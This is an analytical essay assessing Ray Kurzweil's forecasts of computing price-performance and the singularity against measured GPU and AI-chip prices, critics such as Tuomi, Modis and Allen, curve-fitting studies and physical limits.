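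Kurzweil used the main text's figures to date the singularity, his name for a period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life. At 10^17 cps per $1,000, spending $1 trillion a year would add 10^26 cps of capacity each year, about as much as all living human brains have. He didn't think this would change human capability profoundly enough to be the singularity. By the mid-2040s, the same spending would add 10^35 cps a year, a billion times the capacity of all human brains, so he set the singularity at 2045.

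AI Impacts points out that the billionfold threshold seems arbitrary. If each year's new hardware matched all human brains in the early 2030s, that could already be very disruptive. The threshold also greatly affects the date, since a billionfold increase is 30 doublings, which would take about 50 years at the recent rate. Kurzweil's comparison is also uneven because it sets one year's new hardware against the total stock of brains, but this matters little if computers last only a few years.

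Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence and expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain. He wrote that the resolution of brain scans and the size of databases about the brain were both doubling every year. He concluded that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires conversing so well that judges can't tell it from a human. The growth in brain data doesn't show how much data reverse engineering the brain would require.

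Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen attacked this part of the argument in an October 2011 essay with Mark Greaves. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists the three routes Allen considered for producing the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought that understanding the brain well enough by 2045 would require science to speed up massively.

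Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, replied that Allen had apparently not read the book. Allen cited only the 2001 essay and didn't respond to the book's arguments. Since 1999, Kurzweil had heard the complaint that software lags behind hardware. His criticism of the citations was fair, but exponential growth in brain data doesn't guarantee exponential growth in understanding. The most capable AI systems have since come from training large neural networks on text and other data, which is closer to Allen's third route than to Kurzweil's plan of copying the brain.

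### How the formula compares with actual prices

For 2025, the formula gives 5 × 10^16 cps per $1,000, nearly 300 times what the average AI chip delivered per $1,000 at the end of that year. The formula had reached the chips' actual level by mid-2017, so actual price-performance was about eight years behind. The formula's doubling time for 2025 was also too short, at 0.9 years compared with the measured 1.7 years.

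The shortfall didn't begin with AI chips. The laptops in Moravec's articles and the RX 7600 graphics card give a rough idea of how it grew:

| Year | Machine | Actual speed per $1,000 | Formula | Formula ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | iBook laptop | 3.1 × 10^8 | 1.4 × 10^9 | 5 |
| 2008 | MacBook laptop | 9.1 × 10^9 | 3.1 × 10^11 | 35 |
| 2023 | RX 7600, 32-bit | 7.9 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 140 |
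| 2025 | Average AI chip, 8-bit | 1.75 × 10^14 | 5.0 × 10^16 | 290 |

The comparison isn't exact, since the laptops' speeds are measured in instructions and the others' in arithmetic operations. The laptop prices also include a screen and a battery, while the last two prices cover only part of a computer. But these differences can't explain a gap of two orders of magnitude.

Inflation accounts for a little of the 2025 gap. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that his chart of 49 machines used constant dollars. The 2005 appendix doesn't mention inflation, but it uses the same formula, so it probably uses constant dollars too. A budget of $1,000 at the turn of the century was worth nearly $2,000 in 2025. Using the larger budget would cut the gap from about 290 times to about 150 times, a reduction equal to less than one doubling of price-performance.

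Kurzweil also assumed that, from 2000 on, computers would mostly do neural-network calculations, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. He was partly right, since Nvidia's H100 does 30 times as many 8-bit matrix operations per dollar as ordinary 32-bit operations. The comparison with AI chips at 8 bits already includes this gain, and the formula still overshoots by a factor of nearly 300.

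The assumption that growth would keep accelerating caused only a small part of the error. If Kurzweil had started from the formula's value for 2005, 4.9 × 10^10 cps, and kept that year's doubling time of 1.1 years, his forecast for 2025 would have been 10^16 cps per $1,000, still 57 times too high. The acceleration after 2005 made the forecast another five times higher. The larger problems were a starting level that was probably too high and a doubling time that was already too short.

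If the price-performance of AI chips keeps doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy 10^16 eight-bit operations per second around the end of 2035, twelve years later than Kurzweil's date. If it doubles every 2.3 years, the slow end of Epoch AI's range, that will happen around 2039.

### Tuomi's challenge to the data

In 2002, Tuomi argued that Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, had never described the industry accurately. The transistor count of Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, then every 33 months, and every 54 months across the Pentium families of the 1990s. The processors' ratings in millions of instructions per second (MIPS) took a little over three years to double, and stopped rising for about three and a half years after 1982.

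Kurzweil's curve shows computing per dollar, so Tuomi's evidence on prices is more relevant. Economists had found that computer prices, adjusted for quality, fell 20% to 30% a year up to about 1990. Tuomi mistakenly translated this into halving every 45 or 32 months, which is how long prices *rising* at those rates would take to double. A price that falls 20% a year halves in 37 months, and one that falls 30% a year halves in 23. Both are still much slower than halving every year.

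But these price indexes estimate how much buyers value improvements in speed, memory and other features, not how many calculations a dollar buys, and buyers may not be willing to pay twice as much for twice the speed. And one series Tuomi cites supports Kurzweil's claim of acceleration. Prices of desktop computers fell 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% a year until 1994 and 41% a year until 1999, so the halving time dropped from 3.5 years to 1.3. Another method, by the economist Ariel Pakes, gives a fall of only about 17% a year for 1995–2000.

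Kurzweil answered Tuomi with two computers he had used: a quarter-MIPS machine at MIT in 1967 that cost several million dollars, and a 1,000-MIPS machine he had recently bought for $2,000. He wrote that if Tuomi were right, these machines "never really existed". He accused Tuomi of trying to prove that information technology was "flat (i.e., linear)".

*Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that Tuomi never said progress was linear. Tuomi used "exponential" in the strict sense of a constant growth rate, while Kurzweil used it loosely for any very fast growth. Between Kurzweil's two machines, MIPS per dollar doubled every 18 to 20 months on average, assuming "several million" means two to five million dollars and he bought the second machine in 2002 or 2003. That is far from linear, but two points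 can't show whether growth was speeding up. The second machine also fell well short of Kurzweil's own formula, providing 5 × 10^8 instructions per second per $1,000, while the formula gives 8 × 10^9 for 2002.

Kurzweil wrote in the 2005 book that "every aspect" of information technology was growing exponentially, but MIRI found exceptions. The book's chart of processor clock speeds used a 2002 industry forecast that ran to 2016, but clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004. Memory chip capacity doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. MIPS per dollar, the measure closest to Kurzweil's curve, was still growing exponentially in MIRI's inflation-adjusted data.

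### Which curve fits best

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) formally tested whether growth had accelerated. They used six measures: data storage, transmission speed and computing speed, each with and without accounting for cost. Five of the six series started in the nineteenth century. The researchers expressed prices in constant 2004 dollars, kept only machines that set a new record, and allowed for the tendency of one above-trend machine to follow another.

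Their main model has the form y = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ), where y is performance, t is time, and α, β and λ are fitted to the data. As λ approaches zero, the curve approaches an exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks steadily until performance becomes infinite at a finite date. The best-fitting λ was negative for all six measures, and its difference from zero was statistically significant in each case. This is good evidence that long-run growth was faster than exponential, as Kurzweil had said.

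It is weak evidence for Kurzweil's particular curve. Nagy and colleagues also fitted a double exponential and a pair of plain exponentials joined at a break, and compared the fits using a score that penalizes extra parameters. The pair of exponentials scored better than the main model on five of the six measures, and the double exponential scored worse than the main model on four, but the differences were too small to show which model was best. A single speed-up around World War II, like the one Nordhaus found, could therefore produce much the same historical record as continuous acceleration.

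The curves are close together in the past but diverge widely in the future, because the doubling time stays constant after a single speed-up but keeps falling in Kurzweil's formula. Nagy and colleagues warned that a formula that fits past data well may not predict reliably. Prices since then have not followed Kurzweil's formula. Its doubling time had fallen to 1.1 years by 2005, but GPU price-performance has since doubled only about every 2 to 2.5 years.

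## Kurzweil's 2024 chart and the dispute over extending the trend

Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, has a new chart of the best computing price-performance achieved between 1939 and 2023, in cps per constant 2023 dollar. The chart covers only programmable computers, though Kurzweil writes that rough figures for earlier machines extend the trend back to at least the 1880s. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line.

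### A nearly constant doubling time

Kurzweil gave the chart's endpoints in a radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). A dollar bought 0.000007 cps in 1939 and 135 billion at the latest point. He called this a 75-quadrillion-fold gain, although those endpoints give 19 quadrillion. The discrepancy is only two doublings out of more than fifty. The book gives gains for three other periods, and each implies a doubling time:

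| Period | Gain in computing per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1939–2023 | 1.9 × 10^16 | 19 months |
| 1959–2023 | 1.6 × 10^12 | 19 months |
| 1969–2016 | 2.8 × 10^9 | 18 months |
| 2005–2023 | 11,200 | 16 months |

Kurzweil writes that price-performance doubles about every sixteen months. That is the rate since 2005, but the rate over the whole chart is slower. A reader's review, *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), fitted a line through most of the points and got a doubling time of 18.4 months.

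Growth in price-performance has sped up a little since 2005, but far less than Kurzweil forecast. In his 2005 formula, the doubling time falls from 2.5 years in 1939 to 0.9 years in 2023. He told Science Friday that his 2024 chart was "an absolutely straight line", which would mean that the doubling time hasn't changed. This is hard to reconcile with the double exponential growth he claimed in 2005.

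Kurzweil's formula implied that computing per dollar would grow about 220,000-fold from 2005 to 2023, twenty times the gain he now reports. His latest point, for 2023, is 1.35 × 10^14 cps per $1,000, one-eightieth of the formula's value. The new data also imply about 1.2 × 10^10 cps per $1,000 in 2005, so the formula was already four times too high in the year he published it. Adjusting for inflation since 2000 would reduce the 2023 gap from a factor of 80 to about 45.

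### The brain estimate and the schedule

In 2005, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one human brain by 2023. His new book lowers the estimate of that power from 10^16 cps to 10^14, according to *Will our children become cyborgs?*. The hardware fell short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 80, so his prediction came true only under the new one.

The lower estimate may well be better, since it matches Moravec's and is only ten times below the figure Carlsmith favored in 2020. But by the original estimate, Kurzweil's forecast failed. Even if price-performance keeps doubling every sixteen months, $1,000 won't buy 10^16 cps until about 2031.

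Kurzweil nevertheless writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity", which he still expects around 2045. The hardware is well behind the schedule in his earlier book. At one doubling every sixteen months, $1,000 will buy 10^17 cps in about 2036 instead of the early 2030s, and 10^26 in about 2076 instead of the mid-2040s.

In the new book, Kurzweil sets an easier goal for 2045, expanding each person's intelligence "many millions-fold". If one brain is 10^14 cps, a millionfold expansion takes 10^20 cps. That would cost about $8,000 in 2045 at the sixteen-month rate, so the date is still possible as far as hardware is concerned.

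Kurzweil's claim to be on schedule is easier to defend for AI itself. Since 1999 he has predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. While he was drafting the book, the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus was between the 2040s and the 2050s, but by May 2022 it had moved to 2029.

### Why the chart rises faster than GPU prices

Over 18 years, Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.46 years for GPUs gives a 160-fold gain, one-seventieth of Kurzweil's 11,200-fold. Low precision and generous pricing look like obvious explanations, but they account for little of the difference. Here is what happens if Kurzweil's 2005 starting level stays the same and only the 2023 machine changes:

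| 2023 endpoint | Operations per second per $1,000 | Gain since 2005 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's latest point | 1.35 × 10^14 | 11,200 | 16 months |
| The same machine at three times the price | 4.5 × 10^13 | 3,700 | 18 months |
| RX 7600 gaming card, 32-bit | 7.9 × 10^13 | 6,600 | 17 months |
| RTX 4090 gaming card, 8-bit | 4.1 × 10^14 | 34,000 | 14 months |

The doubling time is 17 months even with an ordinary gaming card at 32 bits. The RTX 4090 has three times the price-performance of Kurzweil's latest point, so his chart doesn't show the true record if 8-bit matrix operations count.

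Most of the difference comes from the starting point. Kurzweil's 2005 figure is 12 million cps per dollar, close to that of Moravec's 2008 MacBook, so it probably belongs to a computer with an ordinary processor. Extrapolating back from the RX 7600 at Epoch AI's rate suggests that a graphics card in 2005 would have given about 500 million operations per second per dollar, 40 times as much. Kurzweil's chart includes the jump from ordinary processors to GPUs, which happened before Epoch AI's data start.

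The best GPUs improved more slowly than GPUs in general, so choosing record machines doesn't explain the gap either if those machines are all GPUs.

The jump was a real gain for anyone whose work suits a GPU. In 2005, programmers could do little with graphics cards except graphics, and Nvidia released its tools for general programming only in 2007. But people who already use GPUs can't get that gain again, so Epoch AI's slower rate is a better guide to their next decade, unless another kind of chip takes over.

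### What a rented chip costs

The last two machines on Kurzweil's chart are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs for neural networks. Google rented them out but didn't sell them, so Kurzweil had to work out a price.

AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* shows how much an estimate of price-performance depends on how the price is calculated. It multiplied Google's rental price of $6.50 an hour by about three years of continuous use to get $171,000, or roughly a billion FLOP/s per dollar. Counting only one year of rent would have tripled the estimated performance per dollar for the same machine.

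The 2023 machine on Kurzweil's chart was probably the TPU v5e, whose peak speed is 393 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At 135 billion operations per second per dollar, it would cost $2,900, or 11 cents an hour over three years. Renting an H100, which is five times as fast, cost 25 times that hourly price in October 2026. Kurzweil seems to have counted far fewer hours or used something closer to a purchase price. Rents can also rise while hardware price-performance improves. Google raised the price of its seven-year-old TPU v2, according to The Next Platform's *Lots Of Questions On Google’s “Trillium” TPU v6, A Few Answers*.

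The choice of price matters more for anyone extending the chart past 2023. At the procurement cost that Epoch AI uses for Google's newer TPU v6e, $1,000 bought 4.5 × 10^14 eight-bit operations per second in late 2025, slightly above Kurzweil's sixteen-month line. At the price customers pay for Nvidia's GB300, $1,000 bought 1.8 × 10^14, less than half the line's value.

The TPU's advantage is smaller in actual use. In 2026 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis compared the cost of running AI models, using the price an outside buyer would pay for a TPU. A million tokens (fragments of words) cost $0.18 on Ironwood, the Google TPU that followed the v6e, compared with $0.22 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.28 on its B300. Ironwood was therefore 1.2 to 1.5 times as cost-effective, whereas Epoch AI's figures for peak speed and procurement cost make the v6e 2.5 to 3.3 times as cost-effective as comparable Nvidia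 products.

### New technologies or S-curves

Kurzweil argues that the trend will continue because price-performance kept growing as engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expects new technologies to take over when transistors reach their physical limits.

The investor Steve Jurvetson, who publishes updated versions of Kurzweil's chart, agrees. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023) reports that computing per dollar had doubled every year for the previous 35 years, which is faster than Kurzweil's data show. In *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), Jurvetson recommends that businesses plan on another 20 years of the trend.

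Five technologies are a small sample, and Jurvetson plots only the machines on the frontier. He leaves out thousands below it, including everything Intel made in the last 15 years. This is reasonable for measuring the frontier, but omitting the failures can make each change of technology look more inevitable than it was.

It's also unclear whether a sixth technology has arrived. Jurvetson describes a shift from Intel's processors to GPUs and now to custom AI chips, but these are all integrated circuits. Much of the gain comes from specialization. In an Intel Skylake processor core, about 21% of the silicon does arithmetic and 30% is control circuitry. In Google's second TPU, the shares are 39% and 2%. Devoting all of a chip's silicon to arithmetic would give it only 2.6 times the TPU's share, so designers can't keep making gains this way for long.

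Jurvetson's candidate for the next step is analog computing inside memory chips, which avoids moving data back and forth. But its point on the chart, for a chip from Mythic, is a prediction for 2026 that assumes a more modern manufacturing process.

Even if a successor arrives, it may arrive late. *Will our children become cyborgs?* points out that price-performance on Kurzweil's new chart was flat from 1978 to 1988 and took another five or six years to return to the trend. Nordhaus also found slow growth between 1975 and 1985. A stall that long would matter a great deal to a forecast for 2045, even if it were barely visible on an 84-year chart.

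The physicist Theodore Modis expects the whole sequence of technologies to level off. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth follows an S-curve:

X(t) = M ÷ (1 + e^(−α(t − t0)))

Here M is the ceiling, t0 is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. The growth rate is proportional to both the current level and the remaining distance to the ceiling, so the early part of the curve looks exponential. When the curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early growth is too high by p ÷ (1 − p), which is 11% at a tenth of the ceiling and 100% at half.

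Modis thinks most people would notice a 15% deviation from exponential growth, which occurs when a trend reaches 13% of its ceiling and can still grow about sevenfold. He also argues that a trend can't seriously affect society until it reaches roughly a tenth of its ceiling. He concludes from US oil production, transistor counts and world population that Kurzweil's trends had at most a 14-fold increase left.

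Modis responds to the successive-technologies argument that a chain of small S-curves can look like endless growth, but the chain itself follows a larger S-curve, which also flattens. Something like this must eventually be true, because no physical quantity can grow exponentially forever, but it is hard to predict where the limit is.

Modis's own population example shows how hard that is. He gets a ceiling of roughly 10 billion people from twentieth-century data. When he uses data for the past 2,000 years, he gets 1.75 trillion, with an uncertainty of up to 75% either way.

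His nearer-term forecasts did badly. He expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold before leveling off in the late 2020s. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion transistors, 26 times as many as the 2012 Intel chip on his chart, although the H100 is a graphics processor and not strictly part of the series. He also expected internet use outside the US and the European Union to level off at 33% within about ten years. By 2023, about two-thirds of the world's population was online.

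### The forecast of a thousandfold gain by 2030

The 2023 LessWrong forum essay that added the RX 7600 to Kurzweil's older chart took the opposite view from Modis. Its author argued that studies of recent GPUs cover only one technology as it matures and miss the next one. Extending the accelerating curve gave a gain of about 1,000 times by 2030, while a plain exponential gave about 10 times. The author stressed that these were rough numbers. Kurzweil's formula gives about 260 times for the same seven years.

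The essay put the doubling time in 2023 at 0.93 years, which implies an eightfold gain from early 2023 to late 2025. Epoch AI found that the average AI chip's price-performance rose 2.5-fold over that period. For the total gain since early 2023 to reach 1,000-fold by the end of 2030, price-performance would now have to double every seven months. A 10-fold gain would require a doubling only every two and a half years. At Epoch AI's measured doubling time of 1.7 years, the gain would be about 19-fold.

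Chips bought in 2025 were 91% better value than those bought in 2024, mainly because of the switch to Blackwell chips. The jump therefore gives defenders of the accelerating curve little evidence of lasting acceleration.

### Physical limits

Commenters on the essay objected that transistors can't be smaller than atoms. Stacking them saves space but not energy, so most transistors in a tall stack would have to stay off to avoid overheating. The author replied that the chart measures price as well as speed, and prices can fall even if chips stop improving.

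Price cuts can improve price-performance, but profit margins limit how large they can be. Nvidia had revenue of $61 billion and operating income of $33 billion in the year to January 2024. Selling the same chips at cost would have cut their prices by a factor of 2.2, a little over one doubling of price-performance. AMD, which makes the RX 7600, had operating income of only $0.4 billion on revenue of about $23 billion. Cheaper manufacturing could lower prices further, but that also takes continued engineering progress.

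Kurzweil told Science Friday that computing is "very, very far" from its ultimate physical limits. He is right about the energy today's chips use. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. An H100 uses about 3.5 × 10^−13 joules for each 8-bit operation. Even if one operation erases a few hundred bits, the chip uses several hundred thousand times the minimum for erasing them.

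The Landauer limit is a problem for Kurzweil's dates for the 2040s, though. His 2005 book projected that $1,000 would buy 10^26 cps. If each calculation erased just one bit, this computer would draw 290 kilowatts at the limit. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost more than the computer within a day and a half.

Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle get around the limit. But it needs more operations and more space for the same work, and nobody has built a competitive reversible machine. Thermal noise also makes it hard to approach the limit. Hardware can still improve a great deal before reaching these limits, but probably not by the factor of nearly a trillion that separates Kurzweil's latest point from 10^26 cps per $1,000.

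### The cost of a given AI result

AI users mostly care what a result costs, and that cost has fallen much faster than the price of hardware. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than that average, dropping 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

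Hardware improving at 49% a year accounts for only a factor of 1.5 of the 13. The remaining factor of nearly nine must come from other sources, such as better training methods, smaller models that match older large ones, and more efficient software for running them. The falling cost of AI results is therefore poor evidence for Kurzweil's hardware curve. But it does mean a forecast based only on hardware prices can badly underestimate how quickly an AI capability becomes affordable once someone has developed it.
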